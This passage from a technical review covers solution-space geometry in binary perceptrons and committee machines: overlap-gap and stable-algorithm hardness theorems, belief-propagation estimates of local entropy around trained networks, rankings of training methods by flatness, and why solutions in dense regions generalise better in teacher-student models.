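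The theorem has two limitations. The constants in its construction correspond to a load of only about 0.0001 at margin zero. Also, a connected cluster need not be a dense region. Abbe and colleagues picture theirs as a very wide but thin web, which can have a large diameter even if most settings near it are not solutions.

Another theorem in the same paper supports the margin-based explanation of dense regions. At any load where solutions with a margin above κ exist, almost all of them belong to clusters of margin-κ solutions with diameter proportional to N. It follows that the symmetric perceptron has large clusters at every load below capacity, and so does the ordinary perceptron, assuming its capacity changes continuously with the margin.

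### The overlap gap property

Zecchina and Perrupato conjecture an overlap gap above the break-up load. The conjectured gap is a case of the overlap gap property, which means that no two solutions of a problem have an overlap in some intermediate range. Proofs of hardness need a stronger form, in which the gap also applies to pairs of solutions for two different but correlated training sets.

Suppose the forbidden range is 0.7 to 0.9. We run an algorithm on one training set, then replace the data little by little until all of it is new, rerunning the algorithm at each step. The overlap between the current output and the first one starts at 1 and, if the output depends enough on the data, ends below 0.7. If the algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes in the data change its output only slightly, the overlap must pass through the forbidden range, so the algorithm must fail at some step.

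Mathematicians can prove an overlap gap at lower loads by considering larger groups of solutions. For the symmetric perceptron with κ = 1, which has a capacity of 1.82, Gamarnik and colleagues proved in 2022 that the gap appears by a load of 1.71 for pairs and 1.667 for triples. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) describes a significant difference between the loads in results of this kind and the load of about 1.58 at which local-entropy calculations predict that algorithms fail.

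The property does not rule out every efficient algorithm. Gaussian elimination solves large random systems of equations in true-or-false variables even when their solutions are frozen. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) cites other work showing that an overlap gap does not always imply that a problem is computationally hard.

### Stable algorithms and isolated solutions

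Gong, Huang and colleagues showed in April 2026, in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, that no stable algorithm can reliably find an isolated solution of the binary perceptron with Gaussian inputs, at any fixed load and margin. The existence of a rare cluster does not, on its own, rule out algorithms that find isolated solutions.

Suppose each input x is mixed with a little fresh noise x′ to become √(1 − η)·x + √η·x′, where η shrinks to 0 more slowly than (ln N)/N. An algorithm is stable if, with probability approaching 1, this change moves its output by a vanishing fraction of √N. It counts as finding an isolated solution if its output is close enough to one. For an output of ±1 weights, this means that its distance from the solution is at most 1/36 of the distance that isolates the solution. For large N, a stable algorithm succeeds with probability at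 most (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.842.

The proof has four steps:

1. An isolated solution has almost no margin. Flipping any single weight must misclassify some pattern, so at least one pattern lies very close to the boundary.
2. The added noise is larger than this margin. After the change, the old solution and each setting near it therefore solve the new data with probability at most about ½.
3. If the algorithm usually finds isolated solutions, a small ball around its first output contains exactly one solution of the new data, with some probability S. Since no single setting is too likely to be that solution, the ball can be split into two parts whose chances of containing it have a product of at least 2S²/9.
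4. Settings close together tend to succeed on the same data, so the two parts are at least as likely to contain solutions at the same time as if they were independent. The ball then contains two or more solutions with probability at least 2S²/9, but this probability is at most 1 − S.

The inequality 2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S gives the bound of 0.842. Step 4 uses Pitt's inequality for Gaussian variables. The proof does not use the overlap gap property. Two isolated solutions of the same data are always far apart, but an overlap gap argument would have to compare isolated solutions of different data, and the distance between those is much harder to control.

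A second theorem gives the stronger conclusion that if a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that this solution is isolated approaches 0. The theorem applies to Kim and Roche's 1998 majority algorithm, which inspired the one above. The bound of 0.842 also holds for algorithms that compute each weight as a polynomial of the data with degree well below N/ln N. Under a widely used conjecture, this suggests that finding isolated solutions reliably takes nearly exponential time.

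The first theorem does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds isolated solutions 80% of the time. Gong and colleagues think the true limit on this success rate is 0, but expect a proof to need new ideas.

Li and Schoenbach reached 0 for online algorithms in November 2026. An online algorithm receives the data one input position at a time and must permanently fix the corresponding weight before seeing the next position. It may use unlimited memory and computing time. Near the end, at most one way of setting the remaining weights can give an isolated solution, so the algorithm has to get every one of them right. The remaining positions are interchangeable, so a successful algorithm must in effect use one fixed rule for all of them. But isolation requires that flipping any of these weights misclassify a pattern, which confines the final sums to a thin shell. Sums produced by a fixed rule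 are nearly Gaussian and almost never fall in that shell.

Together with the October theorem, this proves that online algorithms can find only atypical solutions.

### Where efficient algorithms stop

Proofs and estimates for the ordinary binary perceptron at zero margin still leave a wide range of loads undecided:

| Load | What it marks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's algorithm works below it | proof |
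| 0.1 | an algorithm based on discrepancy theory works up to it | proof |
| between 0.327 and 0.367 | exact limit of online algorithms | proof |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | simple algorithms known in 2015 stop working | experiments |
| 0.73 to 0.77 | dense regions break up | replica calculations |
| 0.784 | estimated overlap gap for exact solutions | replica calculation |
| 0.833 | capacity | proof |

*Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) gives the guarantee at 0.1 and leaves open the possibility that better algorithms could close the gap to capacity. Jo and Lee proved the online limit in 2026. Their algorithm may not be stable in the sense of the April theorem, but the November theorem applies to it.

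*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) may lead to a sharper limit. It proves exactly how well the best Lipschitz algorithm can maximise a bounded, continuous score summed over the patterns. The output of a Lipschitz algorithm changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data, however large the network, and many gradient-based methods are of this kind. The answer is given by a control problem for a random process, which has not yet been solved numerically, as it must be to obtain a load for the binary perceptron. The proof uses a branching version of the overlap gap property, in which algorithms succeed only where good weight settings form a densely branching tree. These trees are the closest rigorous counterpart to the physicists' dense regions.

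The load of 0.784 comes from *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, July 2026), which studies solutions that tolerate some errors. The paper offers replica calculations and simulations, not proofs. It uses the coupled-copy calculation with a small number m of copies. If the calculated entropy is negative at a given mutual overlap, no group of m solutions has that overlap. The overlap gap begins at the lowest load where a range of such forbidden overlaps appears.

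The estimate cannot be exact. Any group of four solutions contains groups of three, so the load at which the gap begins cannot rise as the group size m grows. In the calculation, this load falls at first and then rises, which Malatesta and colleagues attribute to the assumption of replica symmetry. They use the lowest value, so the true gap may begin at a lower load. For the symmetric perceptron, the method gives 1.700 for pairs and 1.666 for triples, which agree well with the proved bounds.

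When the calculation allows a fraction of training errors, the overlap gap begins at a higher load. In simulations with 8,000 weights, a message-passing algorithm also reached higher loads when more errors were allowed, and its maximum loads qualitatively followed the calculated curves.

If errors are allowed but each one multiplies a setting's probability by a fixed factor, typical settings stay isolated however mild the penalty, because the probability jumps at the decision boundary. The isolation disappears if the penalty instead grows as the distance past the boundary raised to a power above ½.

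### What a proof for the committee machine would need

As far as these papers show, the evidence for isolated solutions and dense regions in the committee machine still comes only from replica calculations and simulations. Some of the proofs look easier to extend to the committee machine than others, and the arguments below are sketches of possible extensions.

**Isolation with binary weights.** The Poisson step requires only that the patterns are independent and that each one can only remove solutions. Both conditions also hold for a committee machine, so the proof still needs only a lower bound on Δ. In a tree with three hidden units, flipping 1% of one unit's weights changes that unit's vote on 6.4% of random inputs. The vote decides the output only when the other two units disagree, which happens half the time, so the machine's output changes on 3.2% of inputs. This share grows with the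 square root of the number of flips, as it does for a single unit, so the same argument should work for a tree with a fixed number of units. A fully connected machine is harder. If two hidden units have nearly the same weights, swapping them gives a nearby solution with the same output on every pattern, and a proof would have to show that such solutions are rare.

At very low loads, the existence of a connected cluster of solutions follows almost directly from the theorem of Abbe and colleagues. If every hidden unit of a tree learns all the patterns by itself, each unit can move through its own cluster and the votes stay unanimous and correct. With three units, each has a third of the weights, so the machine's load must be a third of the load allowed for a single unit. The argument does not apply at loads where the units cannot each learn every pattern, which include the calculated break-up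 load of 0.558 for a machine with many sign units.

**Hardness for stable algorithms.** Pitt's inequality should still apply, because for a pattern with label +1, raising the sum in any hidden unit can only push the majority vote towards +1. But step 2 of the April proof changes. If a nearby setting has one unit safely right and two barely wrong, it becomes correct if at least one of the two flips, which happens with probability ¾ instead of ½. At least the constant 0.842 would have to change.

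With continuous weights, a proof would have to show that wide flat minima exist. Even for a single unit, Gong and colleagues list as an open problem whether stable algorithms can find small clusters of solutions far from all the others.

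## Flatness of individual trained networks, measured by belief propagation

The replica calculations show that wide flat minima exist in a large committee machine, but not whether a particular training run has ended in one. For small committee machines, belief propagation can be used to check this by estimating what fraction of the weight settings around a trained network are also solutions. Baldassi and colleagues used it in 2019 to compare the solutions that five training methods reach.

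### Messages between weights and patterns

In a problem with many variables and many constraints, belief propagation estimates how the solutions are distributed over each variable's possible values. According to *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (2026), physicists had the closely related replica-symmetric cavity method before they knew of the algorithm. The two lines of work came together between 2000 and 2005.

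For a committee machine, belief propagation runs on a graph that links the weights, which are the variables, to the training patterns, which are the constraints. With 15 weights, three hidden units and two patterns, the graph has one node for each weight. Each pattern adds three nodes for the sums in the hidden units, each linked to five weights. It also adds three nodes for the units' votes and one for the majority, which must match the label.

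Belief propagation is exact only on graphs without loops. This graph has loops even when the machine is a tree, because any two weights of the same unit are both connected to every pattern. With random inputs the loops cause little error, since each weight is only one of many terms in its unit's sum. Baldassi and colleagues report that the estimates approach the correct values as the machine grows, and that agreement with the replica results was already quite good with 999 weights.

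Each round of the algorithm has four steps, given here for a pattern with label +1:

1. Each weight passes its current mean m and variance s to every pattern. The message to a given pattern uses only information from the other patterns, so that a pattern's own influence does not come back to it as new evidence.
2. At each pattern, a unit's sum has many nearly independent terms. By the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian, with mean c = Σ ξm and variance v = Σ s, where ξ = ±1 is the input. The unit therefore votes +1 with probability p = H(−z), where z = c/√v.
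3. The other units' votes determine how much the majority depends on this unit. Let A be the probability of a correct majority if the unit votes +1, and B the probability if it votes −1. The dependence is h = (A − B)/(A + B).
4. The pattern passes two numbers back to each weight, a push U and a gain in certainty V:

U = (ξ/√v) · 2h·g(z)/(1 + h(2p − 1))  and  V = U² + (ξz/√v)·U

Here g is the density of the standard normal distribution, and c and v leave out the weight that receives the message.

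The algorithm then sums the messages each weight has received. The weight's new inverse variance is ζ = χ + ΣV, and its new mean is ΣU/ζ. After every round, the algorithm adjusts χ so that the average squared weight is 1, which keeps the weight vectors at a fixed length.

The third step is where the majority vote comes in. With three hidden units, h depends on how likely the other two are to vote correctly:

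| Other two units vote correctly with probability | A | B | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If the other two are already likely to be right, the pattern barely affects the third unit's weights.

The first round can be worked out by hand for 999 weights, three units and 999 patterns, with every weight starting at mean 0 and variance 1. Each sum has 333 terms, so v = 333, every p is ½ and every h is 0.5. Each pattern then contributes U = ±0.022 and V = 0.0005 to each weight. Over 999 patterns, the U terms have random signs and typically add up to ±0.69, while the V terms add up to 0.48. To keep the average squared weight at 1, χ drops to about 0.88. A typical weight now has a mean of ±0.51 and a variance of 0.74, so one round already gives a fair indication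 of its sign.

With continuous weights, a message is in principle a whole curve over the weight's possible values. Two numbers are enough to describe it because a single weight changes a sum of hundreds of terms only slightly, so the logarithm of the curve is close to a parabola and the curve itself is close to Gaussian.

For binary weights, the mean m is enough, because the variance is 1 − m². Malatesta and colleagues simplify further with approximate message passing, which keeps one mean per weight instead of a separate message for each pattern, and adds a correction term to compensate. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 patterns, the algorithm handles thousands of numbers instead of millions.

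### From messages to the volume of solutions

When the messages stop changing, they give an estimate of the total volume of solutions. The estimate adds one term for every node in the graph and subtracts one for every link, because the nodes at both ends have already counted it. If F is the result divided by N, then

S = F + χ/2 − ½ ln(2πe)

is the logarithm, per weight, of the fraction of all weight settings that are solutions. The term χ/2 cancels the effect of the length constraint, and the last term, 1.419, is the log-volume per weight of the whole sphere of allowed settings. Without any patterns, χ = 1 and F = ½ ln 2π = 0.919, so S is 0, as it should be.

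For a tree with three hidden units, this works up to a load of about 1.76. Above that load, the solutions split into clusters and plain belief propagation does not converge, because it treats the weights that meet at a pattern as independent once that pattern is removed.

Clusters break this assumption. Suppose, for example, that the solutions for two weights form two equal clusters, one near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). Each weight taken alone is equally likely to be near 1 or −1. An algorithm that treats the weights as independent puts half of the probability near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where there are no solutions.

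### The neighbourhood of one trained network

To study a single trained network with weights w̃, Baldassi and colleagues make one change to the algorithm. They multiply the distribution of each weight x by a Gaussian centred on its trained value,

exp(−λ(x − w̃)²/2)

which has a standard deviation of 1/√λ. In the update rules this only adds λ to ζ and λw̃ to ΣU. Large values of λ confine the count to the immediate surroundings of the trained network, and smaller values let it spread out.

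The distance d in these measurements is half the average squared difference per weight, which equals 1 minus the overlap. A solution at distance d therefore counts with weight e^(−λNd). When N is large, nearly all of the weighted volume comes from a single distance, so the logarithm of the total per weight is

F(λ) = S(d) − λd

The algorithm gives both F(λ) and the average distance d for each λ. Adding λd to F(λ), a Legendre transform, gives the local entropy S(d) at that distance. Repeating this for many values of λ gives the whole curve S(d).

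Without patterns, the settings at distance d from w̃ form a smaller sphere whose log-volume per weight is ½ ln[d(2 − d)]. Baldassi and colleagues confirmed that the algorithm reproduces this value. In this case, a λ of 0.67 selects an overlap of 0.5, and a λ of about 25 selects 0.98, where the two weight vectors are 11° apart. Subtracting the no-pattern value from S(d) gives the normalised local entropy of the trained network.

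This version often converges at loads where plain belief propagation fails. In a machine with 999 weights, suppose one cluster of solutions lies at distance 0.01 from the trained network and another at 0.3. With λ = 5, the Gaussian reduces the second cluster's weight relative to the first by a factor of e^(5 × 999 × 0.29), or about e^1449, so only the first cluster still matters. If that cluster is a wide minimum, its solutions have no further cluster structure, and the independence assumption holds again.

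The method works only over a limited range of λ. As λ falls, the distant clusters gain weight again, and since they may have far more volume, they eventually disturb the estimate. If the trained network is not a solution because it misclassifies a pattern, a large enough λ confines the algorithm to a region with no solutions, and the messages stop being valid distributions. Baldassi and colleagues note that also counting networks that make a few errors would fix this second problem.

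### The training methods

Least-action learning comes from Mitchison and Durbin's *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (1989), where it greatly outperformed backpropagation, the standard gradient method, at learning random patterns. It changes the weights only when the machine misclassifies a pattern. Among the hidden units that voted wrongly, it picks the one whose sum is closest to 0, which is the easiest to correct, and moves that unit's weights slightly in the right direction. If the label is +1 and the three units have sums of 2, −0.3 and −5, only the second unit changes.

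The method is very fast, and on random patterns it finds solutions at higher loads than gradient descent does. But a pattern stops affecting the weights once the machine classifies it correctly, however narrowly, so the rule does not favour a margin.

The coupled version runs 20 copies of the machine, which start from different random weights and train on the patterns in different orders. After each batch of 100 patterns, every copy moves a small step towards the average of all 20. This pull grows stronger with each pass through the data, though by only about 9% over an average run in the random-pattern test. Training ends when the copies have merged. Coupling leads to flat regions probably because the pull keeps moving copies out of narrow minima, which causes new errors and new corrections. The copies can settle together only where small moves cause few errors.

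The remaining gradient-based method is stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, in a fast and a slow version. Baldassi and colleagues trained a smoothed machine with tanh(βx) units and weight vectors of fixed length, and raised β and the loss parameter γ by hand instead of letting the weights grow.

In the fast schedule, γ starts at 3 and doubles after every pass, so it exceeds 3,000 after ten passes. At such values the loss no longer favours larger margins. In the slow schedule, γ starts at 0.1 and reaches only about 18 after about 13,000 passes, while β rises from 0.5 to about 7.

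Focusing belief propagation applies belief propagation to y coupled copies of the machine. A Gaussian coupling of strength λ links each weight in a copy to the same weight in a common centre. The copies are interchangeable, so their messages are identical and the algorithm needs to store only one set. Each weight receives one extra message, which represents the other y − 1 copies.

The extra message matters more as the coupling λ gets stronger. Suppose y is 10 and a weight has mean 0.4 and variance 0.5, so its inverse variance is 2. If we leave out the term that fixes the length of the centre, the extra message has mean 0.4. Its inverse variance is 0.44 at λ = 0.5, where it has little effect, and 10.8 at λ = 30, where it dominates. Baldassi and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 30 in 30 steps, with up to 200 rounds of messages at each, so that every weight gradually settled on a single value.

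Braunstein and Zecchina showed in 2006 that a simpler form of this trick makes belief propagation a good solver. Each weight's own distribution feeds back into it with a strength ρ that rises from 0 to 1. An explanation came in 2016, when Baldassi and colleagues found that this method has the same fixed points as infinitely strong coupling between y = 1/(1 − ρ) copies. A feedback strength of 0.9 corresponds to ten copies.

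The same 2016 work tests focusing belief propagation on a single unit with 1,001 binary weights at a load of 0.6. As the coupling between copies grew, their overlap moved from the value typical of two different clusters to the value typical of a single cluster, which indicates that the algorithm had settled in one cluster. For the tree with three hidden units and 999 continuous weights, focusing belief propagation finds solutions up to a load of about 2.7. The plain algorithm fails at 1.76, and the capacity is 3.02.

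Coupled copies also help other algorithms. With binary weights at a load of 0.3, simulated annealing on a single unit took time that grew exponentially with the number of weights, N, but with three coupled copies the number of steps grew only as about N^1.7. In a fully connected committee machine with five hidden units and 1,605 binary weights, seven coupled copies raised the load that gradient descent could handle from 0.3 to almost 0.6.

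Pittorino and colleagues use this last method, replicated gradient descent, with continuous weights. They also use Entropy-SGD, which trains one network using a temporary explorer. The explorer takes a few noisy gradient steps while being pulled towards the network's current weights, and the network then moves towards the explorer's average position.

### The ranking on random patterns

For the main comparison, Baldassi and colleagues trained a tree committee machine with 9 hidden units and 999 weights on 1,000 random patterns, a load of about 1. They used the same ten sets of patterns for every method. They chose 9 units over 3 because with 3, a correctly classified pattern already has at least two of the three votes, so a loss function can do little to increase the majority. Many more units would have left too few weights per unit for the central limit theorem to apply.

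| Method | Stops when | Average passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing belief propagation | the copies merge | at most 6,000 rounds of messages |
| Coupled least-action learning | the copies merge | 861 for each of 20 copies |
| Gradient descent, slow | the loss falls to 10⁻⁷ | 12,980 |
| Gradient descent, fast | there are no errors | 770 |
| Least-action learning | there are no errors | 76 |

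The table orders the methods from flattest to narrowest solutions. Focusing belief propagation consistently found very dense regions, and its local entropy curve resembled the theoretical one for the flattest regions. Plain least-action learning was by far the fastest method, but it found solutions in very narrow regions.

The curves extend to a distance of 0.03, where weight vectors are 14° apart, and the plotted scale goes down to −0.2. Rotating every unit's weight vector by 14° in a machine with 9 units changes the output on about 15% of random inputs. A solution whose outputs on the training set were equally sensitive to this rotation would have a normalised local entropy of about −0.16 at that distance.

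Clustering probably does not explain the differences in flatness. The solutions split into clusters at a load of 1.76 for three units and 2.95 for very many units, so a machine with 9 units is presumably still in the unclustered phase at a load of 1. The narrow and flat solutions may well be in the same connected set.

With 10 copies, coupled least-action learning found solutions about as flat as those of slow gradient descent. With 100 copies, its solutions were closer in flatness to those of focusing belief propagation. However, the coupled method made about 17,000 passes in total over 20 copies, more than slow gradient descent.

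The experiment compares whole training recipes, which have different stopping rules. Plain least-action learning and fast gradient descent stopped at the first weights that gave no errors, while the other methods continued training. Part of the gap between fast and slow gradient descent may come from this extra training, which the experiment does not separate from the effect of the slower schedule.

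### The Hessian spectra

Baldassi and colleagues then computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the same solutions, using the smoothed network and squared-error loss described earlier. They set β to the lowest value at which every solution still made no errors.

The least-action solutions required β = 70, while the solutions of the other four methods allowed β = 5. Smoothing mainly affects hidden sums within about 1/β of zero. If the sums follow a standard normal distribution, that is about 1% of them at β = 70 and 16% at β = 5. Smoothing slightly more than 1% of the hidden sums was therefore enough to cause an error in at least one least-action solution.

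At β = 70, the plotted spectra cover eigenvalues from −1,500 to 3,000. Eigenvalues can be negative because the networks were solutions under the original error count and need not be minima of the smoothed loss. Least-action learning had the widest spectrum, followed by fast gradient descent. The three flattest methods were indistinguishable at β = 70 but separated at β = 5, where the plot covers only −5 to 20.

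The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ranks the methods in the same order as local entropy, and focusing belief propagation has the narrowest spectrum at every β. Results were qualitatively the same with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Local entropy covers weight settings up to 14° away in the original network, while the Hessian covers only a single point of a smoothed one. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that both detect the same property, though it was tested on only five methods at a single load.

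Computing a Hessian requires no message passing, so Baldassi and colleagues suggest using its spectrum as a stand-in for local entropy, provided that the weights have a fixed length. The Hessian has about a million entries for this tree and about 50 million for a fully connected machine with 784 inputs and 9 units.

### Where the method breaks down

Correlated inputs make the second step of the algorithm inaccurate. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the patterns constrain only the sum of their two weights. Each weight may be uncertain by 0.7 while their sum is uncertain by only 0.1. Belief propagation treats the weights as independent, so it calculates the uncertainty of the sum as √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1, which is ten times too large.

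Another difficulty with fully connected machines is that their hidden units are interchangeable. If all units start with the same messages, they keep receiving the same messages and never learn different roles. Together, these difficulties prevented Baldassi and colleagues from running focusing belief propagation on a fully connected machine trained on clothing images. Full connection alone does not rule out the method, since it ran successfully in the 2016 work on random patterns, using a fully connected machine with five units and binary weights, up to a load of almost 0.6.

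Measuring the region around an existing solution is easier than finding a solution, because the Gaussian centred on the trained weights distinguishes the hidden units from one another. Baldassi and colleagues, and later Pittorino and colleagues, therefore obtained local entropy curves for other training methods on the image data. No replica calculation exists for such data, so these curves lack the independent check available for random patterns.

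Belief propagation becomes unreliable at very short distances, even on random patterns. The reduction to two numbers is valid only if one weight contributes much less to a hidden sum than the uncertainty of all the others. With 111 weights per unit and no constraint on distance, that uncertainty is about 10.5, while a single weight contributes about 1. At a distance of 0.03 the uncertainty is at most 2.6, and at 0.005 it is about 1, so the approximation no longer holds. For the least-action solutions, the algorithm did not converge at small distances, where the curve of a narrow minimum should fall fastest.

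Flatness is even harder to measure this way in deeper networks. Lucibello, Pittorino and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation*, trained networks with up to three hidden layers by message passing. They gave the units slightly different starting distributions, damped the updates and ran only one round per batch of data, without waiting for convergence. With two hidden layers of 501 binary units, the method misclassified 11.8% of clothing images, against 12.0% for a gradient-based method. But message passing on the full training set converged only with difficulty, and they left computing local entropy from the messages to future work. They measured local energy instead to check that their solutions were flat.

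For general networks, one sampling method picks random directions from the trained weights and measures how far the network can move along each before the loss passes a limit. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses this method and notes that it underestimates the true volume because it covers only the region reachable in straight lines. Sampling makes the underestimate worse, since the volume in n dimensions depends on the nth power of the distance. If 1% of directions in a network with 1,000 weights reach 5% further than the rest, they contribute about 10^19 times as much volume as all the others together, yet a sample of 50 directions has a 60% chance of missing them all. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reduces this error by choosing directions that are more likely to reach far.

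*Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses local entropy at a fixed distance but does not strictly count solutions, which would sharply separate otherwise similar weight settings. Instead, every direction contributes, and lower-loss directions contribute more.

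## Calculated test error of typical solutions and of solutions in dense regions

With random labels, flat and narrow solutions both get half of all new patterns wrong, so comparing their test errors requires a teacher to label the patterns. The first such calculation for dense regions was for the binary perceptron, and most later ones are also for networks with a single trained layer.

### A perceptron taught by a perceptron

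In this model, teacher and student are both sign units with N weights of ±1, and the inputs are random. If their weight vectors have overlap R, the test error is

ε = arccos(R)/π

The test error is 50% at overlap R = 0, 33% at R = 0.5 and 10% at R = 0.95. The replica calculation is much the same as for random labels, except that R is an additional unknown.

According to Scardecchia's review, there are exponentially many solutions up to a load of about 1.245. Above that load, the teacher is the only solution, so a student that fits the patterns makes no test errors. Below it, typical solutions are isolated, but rare dense regions also exist. These regions break up at a load of about 1.1. At least four simple algorithms solve the problem except at loads between roughly 1.0 and 1.5.

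In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues calculated the test error of the solutions that local entropy selects and found it significantly lower than that of typical solutions. The solutions that algorithms find also have lower test error than the theory predicts for typical solutions.

The teacher has zero test error but lies in a narrow minimum, isolated like any typical solution, so flatter solutions do not always generalise better. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the teacher from the other solutions. The calculation supports the weaker claim that a learner unable to identify the teacher does better in a dense region than at a typical solution.

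### A student with more weights than the rule needs

Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, studied networks with more weights than their task seems to require, in a model that the replica method can still handle. The teacher is a sign unit with D weights of ±1, and it labels inputs x with D random entries. The student does not receive x. It receives N features, each of which is the sign of a fixed random combination of the D inputs, and it has one trainable weight of ±1 per feature:

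x̃ᵢ = sign(Fᵢ · x)  and  σ = sign(Σᵢ wᵢx̃ᵢ)

The student here has a fixed random first layer and trains only the second, whereas the committee machine trains the first and keeps the second fixed.

Two ratios describe the problem. The load α is still the number of patterns per trainable weight, and the number of patterns per teacher input determines how much information the data contain about the rule. Increasing N with the second ratio fixed makes the student larger without changing the task.

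With two patterns per teacher input, solutions exist below a load of about 1.045 patterns per student weight, and dense regions that extend over large distances appear below about 0.906. For a teacher with 1,000 inputs and a training set of 2,000 patterns, the student needs about 1,914 weights for solutions to exist and about 2,208 for the dense regions to appear. If the student received the teacher's inputs directly, it would have two patterns per weight, and the teacher would be the only solution because this load is above 1.245.

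As the number of patterns per teacher input falls towards zero, the labels become indistinguishable from random ones. The two thresholds then approach 0.833, the capacity of the binary perceptron with random labels, and 0.729, its break-up load.

Baldassi and colleagues calculated the second threshold with the maximum-margin method they had used for random labels, and they expect the result to be slightly too low. To check it, they ran four algorithms on networks with 201 teacher inputs and 603 patterns, and none found a solution above the calculated threshold.

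Typical solutions remain isolated, narrow minima however many weights the student has, and they still exponentially outnumber the solutions in dense regions. Extra weights help because they make the dense regions appear and then grow.

### Test error as the student grows

Baldassi and colleagues calculated how the test error changes with the number of weights per pattern, 1/α, at three patterns per teacher input. They considered typical solutions with margins of at least 0, 0.107 and 1, solutions with the largest possible margin, and the barycentre of typical solutions. The test error falls steadily in every case as the student grows. The barycentre always has a lower error than the solutions it averages.

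Baldassi and colleagues also tested the effect of the margin, which is largest in the middle of the dense regions. They searched for solutions with zero-temperature Monte Carlo, a random search that rejects any change that makes the fit worse. The test errors of the solutions it found matched the theory. When they required a larger margin, solutions were harder to find but had lower test error.

The solutions found by simulated annealing had the test error calculated for typical solutions. This was expected, because the method samples solutions approximately uniformly when it cools slowly enough. It found solutions only because the networks were small. When the researchers increased the problem size and kept both ratios fixed, it eventually stopped finding them.

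Focusing belief propagation did much better than simulated annealing. With many weights per pattern, its test error was close to that of the barycentre of typical solutions. Two faster methods also clearly beat simulated annealing at 20 weights per pattern: a simplified relative of focusing belief propagation, and BinaryNet, a version of stochastic gradient descent for binary weights. Neither of the two aims to sample solutions uniformly.

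The paper calculates test error for the barycentre and for typical solutions at each margin. Unlike the 2015 work, it does not calculate test error for solutions weighted by local entropy. In this model, the evidence that solutions in dense regions have lower test error therefore comes from the maximum-margin calculation and from simulations.

### Why the middle of many solutions predicts well

The proposed explanation starts from the Bayes-optimal prediction, which is the answer that most solutions give to a new input. Suppose 70% of solutions answer +1. If the teacher's weights are drawn from the same distribution as the student's, every solution is equally likely to be the teacher, so the correct answer is +1 with probability 70%, and no method can do better than predicting +1.

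A single sign unit can reproduce this vote. On a new input, the weighted sums of different solutions scatter symmetrically around the weighted sum of their barycentre, so most solutions output the same sign as the barycentre.

The gain follows from two overlaps. Let q be the overlap between two typical solutions and R their overlap with the teacher, with every weight vector scaled so that its average squared weight is 1. The average of very many solutions has a mean squared weight of q, because the parts in which they differ cancel. Its dot product with the teacher, per weight, is still R. Dividing by its length gives

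overlap of the barycentre with the teacher = R/√q

When the teacher is statistically just another solution, R equals q. If both are 0.8, a typical solution is 36.9° from the teacher and errs on 20.5% of new inputs. The barycentre has overlap 0.8/√0.8 = 0.894 with the teacher, so it is 26.6° away and errs on 14.8%. Much of the gain comes from the first few solutions:

| Solutions averaged | Overlap with the teacher | Test error |
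|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0.859 | 17.1% |
| 10 | 0.883 | 15.5% |
| very many | 0.894 | 14.8% |

A solution deep inside a dense region is surrounded by other solutions, so it should lie close to their barycentre. On this account, its weights alone approximate the vote of the whole population of solutions, while a solution at the edge of the region, or an isolated one, makes its own errors.

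One step in this account is uncertain, because the barycentre of a dense region need not coincide with the barycentre of all solutions. The Bayes-optimal vote counts every solution, and the solutions in dense regions are an exponentially small share of the total. The two barycentres have similar test errors in the 2022 simulations, but weight vectors with the same test error can point in different directions.

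### Averaging in the overparameterised model

The formulas for the 2022 model have the same structure, although R and q are no longer equal. Let M be the covariance between the weighted sums of the student and the teacher on a new input. Let Q_d be the variance of one student's sum and Q the covariance between the sums of two students. The test errors are

typical solution: arccos(M/√Q_d)/π  and  barycentre: arccos(M/√Q)/π

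Since Q is smaller than Q_d, the barycentre always does better.

The difference is particularly large when the student has many weights. For a standard normal input u, sign(u) is 0.80u plus a remainder with variance 1 − 2/π, or 0.363. In a large network, the remainders of different features act like independent noise, so every student's sum contains noise with variance 0.363. As the student grows, the overlap between two typical solutions goes to zero, so their noise becomes independent and averaging removes it. Their sums stay correlated because there are far more features than teacher inputs and very different weights can express nearly the same rule.

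A rough estimate shows that a binary solution can match the barycentre of binary solutions when there are many weights, even though the barycentre's own weights are not binary. Suppose v is the best weighting of the teacher's inputs and each feature has the weight sign(Fᵢ · v). On a new input, the student's sum is then a term proportional to v · x, with variance 0.405·N/D, plus noise with variance 1. The correlation between this sum and v · x is 0.98 with 60 weights per teacher input, which corresponds to 20 weights per pattern in the simulations, but only 0.74 with 3. Focusing belief propagation also approaches the barycentre's test error when there are many weights.

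Below a certain load, Baldassi and colleagues found that the barycentre of solutions with a positive margin has a lower test error than the barycentre of all solutions. This is probably because the student's design differs from the teacher's. In the matched perceptron, counting all solutions equally gives the correct probability of each answer, but that justification doesn't apply here because the teacher is not one of the possible students.

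Zecchina and Perrupato describe another link between dense regions and test error, through robustness. A high-margin solution tolerates small changes to its inputs, so it should give the correct answer on a test input close to a training pattern. This argument is plausible for photographs, where new examples can resemble old ones, but it explains little in the models with random inputs. With 1,000 training patterns of 1,000 inputs each, the training pattern closest to a new one typically has an overlap of only about 0.1 with it, which is an angle of about 84°.

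### Flatness around the best classifier of two clouds

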